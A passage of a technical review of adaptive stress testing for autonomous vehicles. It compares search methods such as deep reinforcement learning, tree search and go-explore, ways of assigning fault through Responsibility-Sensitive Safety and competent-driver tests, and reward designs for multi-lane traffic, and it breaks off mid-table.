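The comparison also puts DRL at a disadvantage because the tree search count stops at the first collision in a rollout, while the DRL count runs until training has converged on a solution. DRL probably found its first collision well before that. The results suggest that DRL was at least six times more efficient where collisions were hard to find, and that tree search found a first collision faster where the pedestrian only had to walk straight ahead.

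### One network for many starting positions

The 2018 network was limited in practice because it needed the simulator's internal state and learned to cause a collision from only one starting scene. In 2019 Koren and Kochenderfer replaced it with a recurrent network, which carries a memory from one step to the next. The new network takes its previous disturbance as input. The starting scene and the past disturbances determine the simulator's present state, so the network can use its memory in place of that state.

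One version trains a separate network for each starting scene. The other trains a single network for all of them by also giving it the starting conditions as input and beginning each training run from a random point within the permitted ranges. The five starting conditions are the pedestrian's position along the road, position across the road, and speed, and the car's position and speed.

To compare the solvers, Koren and Kochenderfer split each dimension in two, which gives 32 regions. They ran the older solvers and the separate recurrent networks at the centre of each region. Splitting each dimension in three would have required 243 searches for every solver.

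| Solver | Collisions found in 32 regions | Average reward of collisions | Best reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCTS | 21 | −193 | −146 |
| 2018 DRL network | 29 | −230 | −139 |
| Recurrent network, one per start | 30 | −236 | −126 |
| Single recurrent network, same 32 centres | 25 | −148 | −99 |
| Single recurrent network, best start in each region | 32 | −134 | −92 |

These rewards use a different formula from the 2018 ones, so their totals are not comparable. The separate recurrent networks matched the 2018 network without access to the simulator's state, which removes one doubt about the earlier comparison. Tree search has a better average than either, but only over the 21 scenes where it found a collision, which may be the easier ones.

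The single network found collisions that were much more likely, even at centre points it had not specifically trained on. It converged after about 100 training iterations, while the separate networks were still improving after 500. However, it found collisions at only 25 of the centre points, compared with 30 for the separate networks, so it missed at least five. An engineer who wants the worst case over a range of approaches would choose the single network, but its failure to find a crash from a particular starting point is weak evidence that the starting point is safe.

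### Searching without the distance hint

All of these searches used the optional distance term as a hint, but for some failures there is no obvious way to measure how close a run came. Without the hint, safe runs differ only in their step rewards, which are highest when the solver does nothing unusual, so it may learn to leave the pedestrian alone.

Koren and Kochenderfer's 2020 experiment tested a solver designed for this situation. Go-explore became known for record scores on *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game in which a player must complete long sequences of moves before earning any points. It keeps a pool of promising moments from earlier runs, called cells, and explores onwards from them:

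1. It picks a cell at random, with higher odds for cells that have a high estimated value or that it has rarely visited.
2. It returns to that moment by replaying the recorded disturbances from the start.
3. It continues from there with random disturbances.
4. It adds any new cells to the pool, and replaces an old cell if the new run reached it with a better score.

In the original game, a cell is a simplified picture of the game's state. To keep the simulator a black box, Koren and Kochenderfer defined a cell by the step number and a rounded version of the latest disturbance. Two runs can therefore share a cell even if the pedestrian is on the kerb in one run and in the road in the other. The pool then keeps only the better-scoring run, which may not be the one closer to a collision.

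Go-explore, Monte Carlo tree search and deep reinforcement learning were tested on three versions of the crosswalk scenario. Deep reinforcement learning now used the recurrent network with proximal policy optimisation, a relative of trust region policy optimisation (TRPO).

| Version | Pedestrian's start | Distance hint | Steps | Solvers that found a collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | −4 m | Yes | 50 | All three |
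| Medium | −6 m | No | 50 | MCTS and go-explore |
| Hard | −6 m | No | 100 | Go-explore only |

The easy version needs no unusual behaviour, but the −6 m start is much harder. Suppose the car starts 35 m away and the pedestrian walks at 1.0 m/s, as the authors described the scene elsewhere that year. To reach the car's path before it has passed, the pedestrian must accelerate at about 0.22 m/s² for over three seconds. That is more than twice the standard deviation at every step, and independent random draws almost never produce such a sequence.

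With the hint, DRL found the most likely collision of the three solvers and was still improving at the end, while MCTS and go-explore barely improved on the first collisions they found. Without the hint, DRL found no collisions. MCTS found more likely collisions than go-explore in the 50-step version, but it failed with 100 steps. The backward algorithm, an additional training stage that starts from a known failure, improved every result.

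Part of this pattern may come from how the solvers sampled disturbances. MCTS and go-explore sampled uniformly from the whole permitted range instead of from the disturbance model. With the limits in the published code, a typical crossing acceleration would then be nearly six standard deviations from zero. Such accelerations push a pedestrian into the road quickly, but the resulting collisions are very unlikely under that model.

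The budget was also small, at 100 iterations with a batch size of 500. If a batch counts simulator steps, as in the 2019 experiment, each solver had 50,000 steps, a sixteenth of what DRL used for one pedestrian in 2018. DRL and MCTS failed within that budget, but they might have succeeded with a longer search.

### Learned predictors of danger

Another remedy for a weak signal is to learn a better one from earlier searches. *Predictive Risk for Efficient Black-Box Validation of Autonomous Vehicles* (Moss, 2021) tests this in a highway scenario where a car controlled by the Intelligent Driver Model approaches a stopped vehicle and the solver controls errors in perceived position. Moss first ran an ordinary AST search with MCTS to produce 1,000 runs, recorded the distance between the vehicles and the closing speed at the end of each run, and trained simple statistical classifiers to separate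 collisions from safe outcomes. A second search added the classifier's output to the reward, which raised it for states that resembled collisions and lowered it for the rest.

With position errors that had a standard deviation of 3, the share of runs that ended in a collision rose from 14% to 64% under the main classifier. With a standard deviation of 2, it rose from 0.4% to 13%, although the classifier had learned from only three collisions. The second gain varied widely across the ten repetitions, with a standard deviation of 14 percentage points. With random bonuses and penalties instead, the shares were 21% and 0.2%, respectively.

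The most likely collisions found by the guided searches were at least as likely as those found by the ordinary searches, so the extra term did not noticeably harm the ranking. It could do so in other problems, because the solver now maximises likelihood plus predicted risk. The prediction task was also easy, because the distance at the end of a run nearly determines whether a collision occurred. A failure that depends on a longer history would be harder to predict from two numbers.

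*Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts* (Du and Driggs-Campbell, 2023) trained its predictor, a neural network, on moments from simulated highway runs that people had labelled as dangerous or safe. The network also estimated its own uncertainty. The reward for Monte Carlo tree search was based on the network's prediction when this uncertainty was low and on the gap to the vehicle ahead when it was high.

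Du and Driggs-Campbell measured the share of each failure run in which the car broke the rules of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formulas for safe distances and proper responses. In one of two starting scenes, the median share rose from 21% with the gap alone to 32% with the human-trained network. A predictor based on the driving software's own estimates of its options made little difference. They dropped the likelihood term because they had no probability model for the discrete manoeuvres of eight surrounding vehicles. Their search therefore finds runs with more dangerous behaviour, which may not be the most likely failures.

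### Solver comparisons on other driving tasks

Koren and colleagues did not include random search in their 2018 results table. A later replication shows why that baseline matters. *Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Giamattei, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024) re-examined a published claim by Haq and colleagues that reinforcement learning beat random testing of a neural driving model in the CARLA simulator. The original code's default collision-detection setting put random testing at a disadvantage.

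Giamattei and colleagues ran each method 20 times on three routes, with four hours per run. When both methods could register collisions properly, reinforcement learning found an average of 6.15, 16.35 and 5.45 violations on the three routes, compared with 6.20, 15.35 and 5.30 for random testing. Under the default setting, random testing had found only 1.70, 5.50 and 1.10, so the original advantage of reinforcement learning came from an unequal way of counting. The team then designed a single-objective deep reinforcement learning agent that outperformed random testing.

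The choice of reward can matter more than the choice of algorithm. *Dynasto* (Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of making one car cause another to crash on a simulated two-lane highway, and counted a collision as valid only if the first car had left a safe distance. A genetic algorithm, which evolves fixed sequences of manoeuvres, found more valid collisions than a reinforcement learner that was rewarded equally for every collision. A learner rewarded for valid collisions then outperformed the genetic algorithm. The best method trained the learner first, then used a genetic algorithm to vary the starting positions and speeds while replaying the learned behaviour. It found 60% to 70% more valid collisions than the learner alone within the same budget.

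Changes to tree search can also affect the kind of collision it finds. Li, Deng and Sun (2026), in *Map-Agnostic And Interactive Safety-Critical Scenario Generation via Multi-Objective Tree Search*, searched for collisions in simulated Hong Kong traffic. Adding terms for comfort and realistic driving to the reward raised the share of successful searches from 75.6% to 85%. They also changed the selection rule so that, deep in the tree or after enough visits, the solver subtracts the uncertainty term instead of adding it, which favors moves that have reliably scored well. This roughly halved the penalty for harsh acceleration and braking, from −107 to −52.

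Neither of these two 2026 methods weighs failures by their probability. Diffusion models come closer. They learn to turn random noise into samples from a target distribution, here the distribution of disturbances that cause failures. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) compares a diffusion model with the cross-entropy method, which repeatedly refits a simpler distribution to the most dangerous samples. The diffusion model matched the failures from random simulation more closely, scoring 0.89 on a density measure against 0.64 for the cross-entropy method, which also missed two prominent groups of failures in one scenario.

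Warner and colleagues compared AST with a diffusion method on the commercial truck software, after training each for 1,000 runs. AST used soft actor-critic, a form of reinforcement learning that also rewards the solver for varying its choices. In 300 further runs, the diffusion method caused only nine collisions, while AST caused one in almost every run. Each collision cost about $0.52 in computing time with diffusion and $0.02 with AST. But the diffusion collisions were far more believable, with an average log-probability of −1,491, compared with −2,870 for AST.

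The AST collisions also followed much the same pattern as one another, a problem known as mode collapse. The crash required an error that shifted the other vehicle to the left, but the solver had also learned to add earlier errors to the right, which Warner and colleagues judged unnecessary. Under their zero-mean noise model, the same collision would have been more likely with those earlier errors set to zero, so AST had not found the most likely version of the collision it kept producing.

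## Restricting the search to collisions that are the car's fault

When any contact counts as a failure, the most likely failure may be one that no driver could have prevented. This happened in Koren and colleagues' 2018 crosswalk tests, both with one pedestrian starting 2 m from the middle of the lane and with two pedestrians. They blamed the pedestrian for these collisions and saw nothing in them that would help a designer improve the car.

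Only the start at 4 m exposed a design fault, the rule that makes the car ignore people at the kerb. To fix this, they suggested making the car respond to people beyond the edge of the road. They also proposed restricting the failure set *E* to collisions for which the car is responsible, which requires a formal definition of responsibility.

Other test methods have the same problem. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) collects analyses of the accidents that several of these methods produced. The surrounding vehicles were to blame for 151 of 192 accidents from the tool AV-Fuzzer, and for all 1,109 from a method that placed vehicles at random and drove them at constant speed. Li and colleagues use the term "false rejection" for a car failing a test that nobody could have passed.

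More sensible road users would remove some of these cases. *AETHER* (2026) compares four driving systems in the same scenes, with recorded traffic that doesn't react to the car and with traffic that does. Reactive traffic cut collisions that were not the car's fault by 0.28 per run, with no clear change in at-fault collisions. But an AST solver can still make a pedestrian act recklessly, so the definition of failure matters too.

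### Safe distances and proper responses

Corso and colleagues (2019) took their definition of fault from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a transparent mathematical standard for self-driving cars. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua developed RSS at Mobileye and described it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). Its rules are meant to prevent all collisions if everyone follows them, so a party that breaks them once a situation has become dangerous is responsible for any resulting collision. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) contains a machine-checked proof that the rules for distances along the road prevent collisions.

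For two road users moving in the same direction, the minimum safe distance along the road is

*d* = *v*₁*ρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v*₁ + *ρa*)²/(2*b*) − *v*₂²/(2*B*)

or zero if this comes out negative. Here *v*₁ is the speed of the one behind, *v*₂ the speed of the one in front, and *ρ* the response time. The first two terms are the distance that the one behind covers before responding, in the worst case while accelerating at *a*. The third is its stopping distance if it then brakes at *b*, the least braking that the rules demand. The last is the distance that the one in front covers while braking as hard as possible, at *B*.

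Corso and colleagues set *ρ* to zero, *a* to 0.1 g, and both *b* and *B* to 0.7 g, or 6.86 m/s². A pedestrian who crosses at right angles has no speed along the road, so the safe distance for a car at 25 mph (11.17 m/s) is 11.17²/(2 × 6.86), or about 9.1 m.

A similar formula, with a required sideways braking of only 0.05 g, gives the safe distance across the road. If a pedestrian walks at 1.0 m/s towards the path of a car that drives straight, that distance is about 1.0 m.

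A situation requires a response only when both distances are too short. The proper response depends on which of them became too short last:

- If it was the distance along the road, the car must brake at *b* or harder, once the response time has passed, until the situation is safe again.
- If it was the distance across the road, both parties must bring their sideways speed to zero. A car that is driving straight already complies and need not brake.

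The second rule covers the pedestrian who walks into the side of a passing car.

### The RSS reward

To build these rules into the search, Corso and colleagues calculated *f*, the fraction of time steps in which the car's response was improper. A collision now belongs to the failure set only if *f* exceeds a threshold that the tester chooses, which must be at least zero and less than one, so a collision in which the car always responded properly no longer counts. The step reward is still −*M*, the negative Mahalanobis distance of the disturbance. A run that ends without a qualifying collision scores −*α* − *βf*, where *f* replaces the distance between car and pedestrian.

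The sign in that last expression looks wrong. With a positive *β*, unsuccessful runs score worse when the car behaves worse, which would steer the search away from bad driving. Corso and colleagues explain the term by assuming that improper behaviour makes a collision more likely, but under that assumption the sign should be reversed.

The researchers trained one solver with the ordinary reward and one with the RSS reward, using trust region policy optimisation on the crosswalk with a single pedestrian. They then sampled 1,000 disturbance sequences from each and kept those that ended in a collision. With the ordinary reward, the car was blameless in the most common type of collision and at fault in far fewer collisions. With the RSS reward, the car behaved improperly at some point in every run that ended in a collision, and in most of these it did so for more than 25% of the run.

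In a typical collision under the ordinary reward, the car slows as the pedestrian approaches, and the pedestrian walks into its side. In the RSS example, the pedestrian walks out in front of the car, which does not stop because of sensor noise. The car's behaviour is improper for the last quarter of the run.

That second collision is more useful to an engineer, although the fault lies in the car's response to bad measurements. The improper fraction treats the car as a whole, so it does not distinguish a planner that ignored a pedestrian from one that never received a usable position.

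The 1,000 sequences also come from a single trained solver for each reward, so they are variations on what that solver learned, and a second training run might have produced a different pattern. The most likely collision in the smaller failure set can never be more likely than the most likely one in the full set. The tester gives up some likelihood for relevance, but the experiment did not measure how much.

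### How the settings decide who is at fault

The RSS reward might have excluded the one useful collision from 2018. Suppose the car starts 35 m from the crosswalk at 11.17 m/s, and the pedestrian starts 4 m from the car's path and walks at 1.0 m/s. If distances are measured from centre to centre, the car comes within 9.1 m of the pedestrian's path after 2.3 seconds, but the pedestrian comes within 1.0 m of the car's path only after 3.0 seconds, just before the impact. The sideways distance is the last to become too short, so RSS only requires the car to keep straight. The car therefore behaves properly throughout under RSS, and the collision does not count as its fault.

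The verdict changes if distances are measured from edge to edge. With the collision box in the published code (2.5 m along the road and 1.4 m across it), the sideways distance becomes too short after 1.6 seconds and the distance along the road after 2.1 seconds. The car should brake from 2.1 seconds on, but it doesn't detect the pedestrian until 2.5 seconds. It is therefore at fault for 0.4 of about 3 seconds, or 13% of the run, and the collision counts if the threshold is below 13%.

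The response time matters as much. Corso and colleagues set it to zero because their simulated car has no built-in delay, and they warned industrial users to choose the parameters with care. Real driving software does have a delay, and a response time of half a second raises the safe distance at 25 mph from 9.1 m to 15.6 m. If a car with that delay began responding 9.1 m from the pedestrian, it would still be travelling at about 8.8 m/s when it reached them.

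*Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) argues for assuming a conservative response time, because one that is too short leaves too small a safety margin. The most common delay in measured runs is too short, since heavy traffic can slow the software down. At ten decisions per second, a response time that the software meets 99% of the time is exceeded about once every ten seconds.

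A car can also drive badly without breaking these rules. Someone standing still at the kerb has no sideways speed, so with a zero response time the safe sideways distance is zero. The rules therefore allow a car to pass a crowded kerb at full speed, although a careful driver would slow down. Corso and colleagues used only the RSS distance rules, and a fuller rule set could treat this case differently.

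The opposite error is also possible. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) points out that, under RSS, a vehicle can be responsible for departing from the proper response even when doing so helped other road users.

The driving benchmark in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) does not blame a car that is standing still when another vehicle hits it, but it avoids the question for pedestrians by holding the car at fault for any contact with a vulnerable road user. Under that rule, every pedestrian collision from the 2018 study would count against the car. The rule is easy to apply and gives developers a reason to be cautious around people, but a search that used it would again return the collisions that Koren and colleagues could learn nothing from.

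### Rewarding unfamiliar collisions

The second remedy of Corso and colleagues leaves blame aside and rewards the solver for finding a failure unlike the ones it already has. They compare two runs as follows:

1. They cut each path into the same number of segments, *n*.
2. They replace each segment by its centre of mass.
3. They measure the distance between each pair of corresponding centres and take the average.

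If *n* is 3 and the centres lie 0, 1 and 2 m apart, the dissimilarity is 1 m. The reward for a new failure is its average dissimilarity to the best failures found so far, multiplied by a weight *γ*, instead of the zero given for an ordinary failure.

The weight *γ* is the number of extra points a collision earns for each metre its path lies further from those of earlier collisions. These points offset an equal increase in the total Mahalanobis distance of the disturbances. The search therefore no longer ranks collisions by likelihood alone, and a collision's score depends on which collisions the solver found before it.

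The test had two cars and two pedestrians. The lead car started 20 m from the crosswalk at 11.1 m/s, with a faster car 17 m behind it. The pedestrians started 3 m from the middle of the lane, one on each side, and walked towards each other at 0.5 m/s. A run counted as a failure if the lead car came within half a metre of a pedestrian or the second car came within half a metre of the lead car. Monte Carlo tree search ran for the same number of iterations with each reward and returned 25 failures each time.

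| Type of failure | Ordinary reward | Dissimilarity reward |
|---|---|---|
| A pedestrian causes it | 25 | 15 |
| The lead car gets too close to a pedestrian | 0 | 4 |
| The second car gets too close to the lead car | 0 | 6 |

With the ordinary reward, the lead car stopped well before the crosswalk every time, and a pedestrian then came up to the car. If the cars use the "in the road" band from the published code, the pedestrian on the far side counts as in the road from the start. The lead car would then brake at once, which fits this result.

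With the new reward, the search found two weaknesses it had missed with the ordinary one: a lead car that brakes too little and a second car that follows too closely. But the car still could not have avoided 15 of the 25 failures. The reward measures how far apart two paths are, regardless of cause, so it also gives the bonus when a pedestrian reaches a stopped car by a new route.

Combining the two remedies would address this, but Corso and colleagues left that to future work. Du and Driggs-Campbell (2019) also used tree search with an augmented reward in a related crosswalk test, described in *Finding Diverse Failure Scenarios in Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Stress Testing*. They found more varied and more relevant failures than ordinary AST did.

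### Using human judgements of danger

For their later highway test, Du and Driggs-Campbell trained a danger predictor on human labels. Unlike RSS, it does not need a formula for every kind of conflict. The labelled moments came from random simulation and earlier AST runs, and the training set had equal numbers of dangerous and safe moments.

During the search, the network scores each moment several times. The mean *μ* of these scores is the predicted danger, and their variance *σ*² indicates how unsure the network is. The step reward is

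(1 − *σ*²)*βμ* + *σ*²*h*

where *h* depends on the gap to the vehicle ahead and *β* brings the two parts to a similar scale.

Du and Driggs-Campbell wanted an onlooker's view because the driving software's own estimates can mislead. Under one existing definition, a moment is critical if the software rates its best action far above the average action. This includes moments when a car is following another at a safe distance with vehicles on both sides, because any lane change would cause a crash, but the situation is not dangerous. Just before an unavoidable crash, all actions are equally bad, so the moment does not count as critical.

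In the sample runs, the search found worse driving with the human labels than with the gap alone. In the run found with the gap alone, the tested car followed too closely at high speed and made one unsafe lane change. The run found with the labels had more dangerous moments of both kinds, with smaller gaps and higher speeds.

People also labelled the dangerous moments in the resulting failures, and the share of such moments varied more widely among runs found with the trained network. That comparison is partly circular, because the reward favoured dangerous moments. The rise in improper behaviour under RSS is better evidence, because the search did not optimise for it. The labels also recorded only danger, not blame, and a moment can be dangerous because another driver has just swerved.

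### Comparing the car with a competent driver

More recent work replaces rules of conduct with a counterfactual test of whether a competent driver would have crashed in the same scene. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (Xiao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) keeps the other vehicle's movements fixed and replays the scene with a model driver in place of the tested software. The collision counts against the software only if the model driver avoids it. The idea comes from UN Regulation 157 on automated lane keeping, which uses a careful and competent driver as its standard.

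The main model driver avoided 88.7% of the collisions that the new method generated in city traffic. It avoided 7.3%, 21.1% and 44.8% of those from three earlier generators, so most of the collisions from those methods revealed little about the tested car. Two other model drivers, one from Japanese guidance and one using RSS, avoided 79.7% and 97.1% of the new method's collisions. All three avoided 73.8%. For the remaining quarter, either whether the car was at fault depends on the choice of model, or no model could have prevented the crash.

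Xiao and colleagues train their solver with rewards for approaching and hitting the tested car, then apply the blame test to the results. Corso and colleagues instead built blame into the failure set. Xiao's method, the newer of the two, has not been applied to crosswalks. Its model drivers respond mainly by braking for vehicles in line with them, and their success rate fell to 57.5% at roundabouts under the main model. Pedestrians and cyclists would need their own models of movement and responsibility.

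In *Teach-to-Crash*, Ghazal, Gaaloul and Maxim (2026) use a simpler test that needs no second simulation. They call a collision avoidable if, at any moment in the last two seconds before impact, the car had at least 5 m of free space to one side or more free space ahead than its stopping distance. They calculate the stopping distance by assuming braking at 6.5 m/s² and adding a 1.5 m margin. They chose these numbers themselves and describe the result as weak evidence of a correctable fault.

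The standards differ considerably even in the simplest case, where a pedestrian appears in front of a car travelling at 25 mph. The table gives the gap the car needs in order to stop. One row uses a driver model from *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024). As in Regulation 157, the modelled driver brakes at 6 m/s² after a delay of 0.35 seconds.

| Standard | Delay | Braking | Gap needed |
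|---|---|---|---|
| The simulated crosswalk car at full braking | None | 9 m/s² | 6.9 m |
| RSS with the settings of Corso and colleagues | None | 6.86 m/s² | 9.1 m |
| The stopping rule of Ghazal and colleagues | None | 6.5 m/s² | 11.1 m |
| The Regulation 157 driver model | 0.35 s | 6 m/s² | 14.3 m |
| RSS with a half-second response time | 0.5 s | 6.86 m/s² | 15.6 m |

If the pedestrian appears 10 m ahead, the simulated car can stop, so a collision would be its fault. The Regulation 157 driver would hit the pedestrian, so under a counterfactual test based on that driver, the same collision would be the pedestrian's fault alone. Under a human standard, an automated car can therefore be cleared of fault for a collision it could have avoided by using its quicker reactions.

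The stopping rule takes the car's speed as given, so a car that drives too fast can appear less responsible for a crash, even if the speed was the mistake. Ghazal and colleagues used language models to direct two vehicles around a simulated car on a highway. When the car drove at up to 60 mph, 39.8% of the collisions were avoidable, and when its target speed fell to about 48 mph, 80.3% were. One of the two comparison methods showed a similar increase, while the other stayed near 31%. The car's stopping distance is about 57 m at the higher speed and 37 m at the lower.

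### Checking the car against its own performance

Li and colleagues do without a model driver by building tests that the car can certainly pass. They use merges, lane changes and intersections where another vehicle has priority and obeys the traffic rules. The tested car always has room to stop and wait. It can also go first if it can reach the crossing point before the other vehicle and then stop behind any vehicle ahead. These limits are calculated from the car's own acceleration and braking, so the car could have avoided any collision in such a test.

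They also ask whether the driving software is rational, which they define as consistent across levels of difficulty. Software that passes a hard case should also pass an easier one, such as the same scene with the other vehicle further away. If it crashes in the easier case, its success in the harder one is evidence that it could have avoided the crash.

Five of the eight open-source driving systems tested failed this check: Apollo, which has separate modules, and all four end-to-end neural networks. These unsafe inconsistencies made up 1.7% to 7.3% of the test cases in the types of scene where they occurred. Errors at the boundary between waiting and going were far more common, reaching 71.5% for one system at intersections with yield signs.

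Inconsistency can also make a car too cautious. A car controlled by one network merged successfully ahead of a vehicle 35 m away. When Li and colleagues added a second vehicle behind the first, at 45 m, the car waited for both, although the second vehicle did not affect whether the merge was safe.

These results limit what an engineer can conclude from any single failure. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) notes that testers often focus on the most critical situations and assume that success there carries over to milder ones. AST can find a collision without this assumption, but an engineer relies on it when a repair passes a test of the original failure scenario and nobody tests milder versions.

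AST can replay a failure exactly, so testing those versions takes little extra work. The tester can move the pedestrian's start or lower the car's speed and apply the same disturbances again. Ranking the versions by difficulty is harder. Li and colleagues derived a ranking for a conflict with one vehicle on a known route. Starting a pedestrian further from the road may not make the scenario easier, because the pedestrian has more distance to cover but may also reach the lane just as the car arrives, as happened with the 4 m start in 2018.

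## Disturbing other vehicles on multi-lane roads

At a crosswalk, the search controls one or two pedestrians, and the car can only brake or keep driving. On a multi-lane road, several drivers surround the car, and they and the car can all change lanes. A solver that picks one of five manoeuvres for each of six neighbouring vehicles has 5⁶, or 15,625, possible combinations at every time step.

The controlled vehicles can also crash into one another. Crashed vehicles stop, which leaves fewer moving vehicles, and the test may end before the tested car faces any danger. Likelihood is harder to define as well. How often a driver cuts in depends on the gaps and speeds at that moment, so a zero-mean Gaussian models it poorly.

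Trinh, Luu and colleagues (2024), in *A novel framework for adaptive stress testing of autonomous vehicles*, applied AST to a simulated four-lane road with 40 vehicles and a speed limit of 25 m/s (90 km/h). The solver chooses whether each vehicle near the tested car changes lanes to the left or right, speeds up, slows down or holds its speed. The tested car receives the exact positions and speeds of the vehicles around it, so the experiment tests its decisions but not its perception.

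### A driving model that also looks back

The tested car combines two published models. One sets its speed and extends the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) by also taking account of the vehicle behind. With the parameters that Trinh and colleagues chose, the acceleration in m/s² is

*a* = 3 × [1 − (*v*/25)⁴ − (*F* − 0.4*R*)²]

if the desired speed equals the speed limit. *F* is the desired gap to the vehicle ahead divided by the actual gap, and *R* is the same ratio for the vehicle behind. When both vehicles travel at the same speed *v*, the desired gap is 10 + 1.5*v* metres.

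The car therefore brakes less for the vehicle ahead when another vehicle follows closely, to leave more room behind. Suppose all three vehicles travel at 20 m/s, which makes the desired gap 40 m, and the vehicle ahead is 20 m away. With no follower, the car brakes at its limit of 5 m/s². With a follower 8 m behind, *F* and 0.4*R* both equal 2 and cancel out, so the car accelerates at about 1.8 m/s².

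The formula also has a flaw: squaring the difference removes its sign. If the vehicle ahead is 80 m away and the follower is still 8 m behind, *F* − 0.4*R* is −1.5, its square is 2.25, and the car brakes at almost 5 m/s² in front of a tailgater. In the paper, the squared term has a plus sign where the standard IDM has a minus. A plus sign would avoid this braking but would make the car accelerate towards a vehicle close ahead, so it is probably a misprint. If the code squares the difference as the formula does, it makes rear-end crashes more likely, and these were the most common type in the results. Trinh and colleagues do not discuss this possibility.

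### The MOBIL lane-change rule

Lane changes follow a rule called MOBIL, short for "minimizing overall braking induced by lane changes". The car changes lane only if two conditions hold:

- *Safety.* The vehicle that would end up behind the car in the new lane must not have to brake harder than a set limit, here 2 m/s².
- *Incentive.* The car's own gain in acceleration, plus a politeness factor times the combined gain of the two vehicles affected, must reach a threshold, here 0.2 m/s². Those two vehicles are the follower in the new lane and the follower in the old one.

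Trinh and colleagues set the politeness factor to zero, so the tested car ignores how a lane change affects other vehicles' acceleration as long as the change is safe. For example, if the car can accelerate at 0.2 m/s² in its own lane and 0.5 m/s² in the next, the gain of 0.3 m/s² is enough for it to change lanes, even if the car behind it in the new lane must go from accelerating at 1 m/s² to braking at 1.9 m/s². With a politeness factor of 0.5, half of that 2.9 m/s² loss would count against the lane change. If the car behind it in the old lane were unaffected, the total would be 0.3 − 1.45 = −1.15 m/s², and the tested car would stay in its lane.

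The safety condition covers only the vehicle already in the target lane, not another driver who moves into the same gap from the far side. In several of the sample crashes, the tested car changes lane to get past a slowing vehicle, and another vehicle enters the same lane at the same moment. A developer could fix this by having the car check the lane beyond the target lane and abandon the move if a vehicle there has started moving into the same gap.

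### Rewarding danger at every step

The reward has the same structure and penalties as the 2018 version, except that a run without a crash loses 1,000 points per second of the shortest time to collision between the tested car and any neighbour, rather than per metre of distance. Each step before the end scores *λΦ* + (1 − *λ*)*Ψ*, where *λ* is a weight between 0 and 1.

*Φ* measures the danger to the tested car from up to six neighbouring vehicles. It is based on time to collision, which is how long two vehicles would take to collide if they kept their present motion. Each neighbour gets a "collision probability", which is 1 if its time to collision with the car is below a threshold, and otherwise the threshold divided by that time. *Φ* is the logarithm of the average of these values. For example, if the threshold is 2 seconds and three neighbours have times to collision of 2, 4 and 8 seconds,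 their values are 1, 0.5 and 0.25, the average is 0.58 and *Φ* is −0.54.

*Ψ* measures how safely those neighbours drive around other vehicles. It uses one minus the same quantity, so it drops when a neighbour comes close to hitting another vehicle. It is meant to prevent the pile-ups that cut tests short. *Φ* is highest when several vehicles close in on the tested car together, which rewards the solver for boxing it in. In one sample crash, the car slowed for a vehicle close ahead, couldn't move left because another vehicle was approaching on that side, and was struck from behind.

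This reward no longer weights failures by their likelihood. Both it and AST's general formula use logarithms of probabilities, but AST uses the probability that a disturbance would occur in ordinary traffic, while *Φ* uses a score for how close a crash is. A neighbour that brakes hard for no reason is not penalised unless it endangers someone else. Trinh and colleagues' table comparing their work with earlier studies lists path likelihood among the main factors in the 2018 reward. For their own reward, it lists only the failure event, collision with the tested car and the safety of other vehicles. The search therefore finds many crashes but does not show which is most likely.

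### 1,087 crashes against 665

The team tested the same driving model with both rewards and counted the crash scenarios. They found 1,087 with the new reward (*λ* = 0.8), 63% more than the 665 with the 2018 reward. The table groups the scenarios by the other vehicle's position just before impact, with percentages calculated from the counts.

| Other vehicle's position | 2018 reward | New reward |
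|---|---|---|
| Behind, same lane | 436 (65.6%) | 611 (56.2%) |
| Ahead, same lane | 152 (22.9%) | 296 (27.2%) |
| Behind, neighbouring lane | 62 (9.3%) | 131 (12.1%) |
| Ahead, neighbouring lane | 15 (2.3%) | 49 (4.5%) |
| Total | 665 | 1,087 |

The new reward led to more crashes of every type and a somewhat broader mix of types. Most of the crashes happened at 20 to 25 m/s, compared with 10 to 15 m/s for the 2018 reward. But the other vehicle was changing lane in 709 of the 1,087 crashes (65%), and the tested car was driving straight ahead in 849 (78%). Many of these crashes may have been unavoidable for any driver. Trinh and colleagues did not filter crashes by fault, whereas Corso and colleagues did so with RSS in 2019.

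The comparison probably put the 2018 reward at a disadvantage. Its step score is based on the Mahalanobis distance, which needs numerical disturbances with a known spread. A choice between five manoeuvres has no such spread, and the paper doesn't explain what replaced it. The solver also trained with a discount factor of 0.8, although AST's objective requires 1. At 0.8, a penalty 20 steps ahead counts for about 1% of its value, and one 100 steps ahead for practically nothing. Runs could last 500 steps, and the 2018 reward takes distance into account only at the end. If both rewards used this discount, the solver had almost no guidance from the 2018 reward for most of each run, while the new reward gave guidance at every step.

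Training with each part of the new reward alone shows what the safety term contributes.

| Weight *λ* | Crashes of the tested car | Runs where other vehicles also hit each other | Runs where only the tested car crashed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (only safety of others) | 766 | 11 (1.4%) | 755 |
| 0.8 | 1,087 | 223 (20.5%) | 864 |
| 1 (only danger to the tested car) | 888 | 238 (26.8%) | 650 |

Without the safety term, more than a quarter of the scenarios included a crash among the other vehicles. The mixed reward with *λ* at 0.8 lowered this share only to a fifth, a much smaller reduction than with the safety term alone. When only runs without such crashes are counted, the mixed reward found 14% more scenarios than the safety term alone.

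The 766 crashes at *λ* = 0 are surprising because the step reward there favoured only safe driving by the other vehicles, yet the tested car crashed more often than under the 2018 reward. The driving model may crash often in dense traffic even when other vehicles do little to disturb it. Running the same traffic with random manoeuvres would have tested this, but Trinh and colleagues report no such baseline. They also give one crash count for each setting, with no spread over repeated training runs.

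### Fitting the weight to California's crash reports

Trinh and colleagues chose *λ* by comparing their simulated crashes with the reports of automated-vehicle crashes in California. They sorted both sets of crashes into three groups, tried eleven values of *λ*, and kept the one that brought the simulated percentages closest to the reported ones.

| Group | California | Simulation, *λ* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
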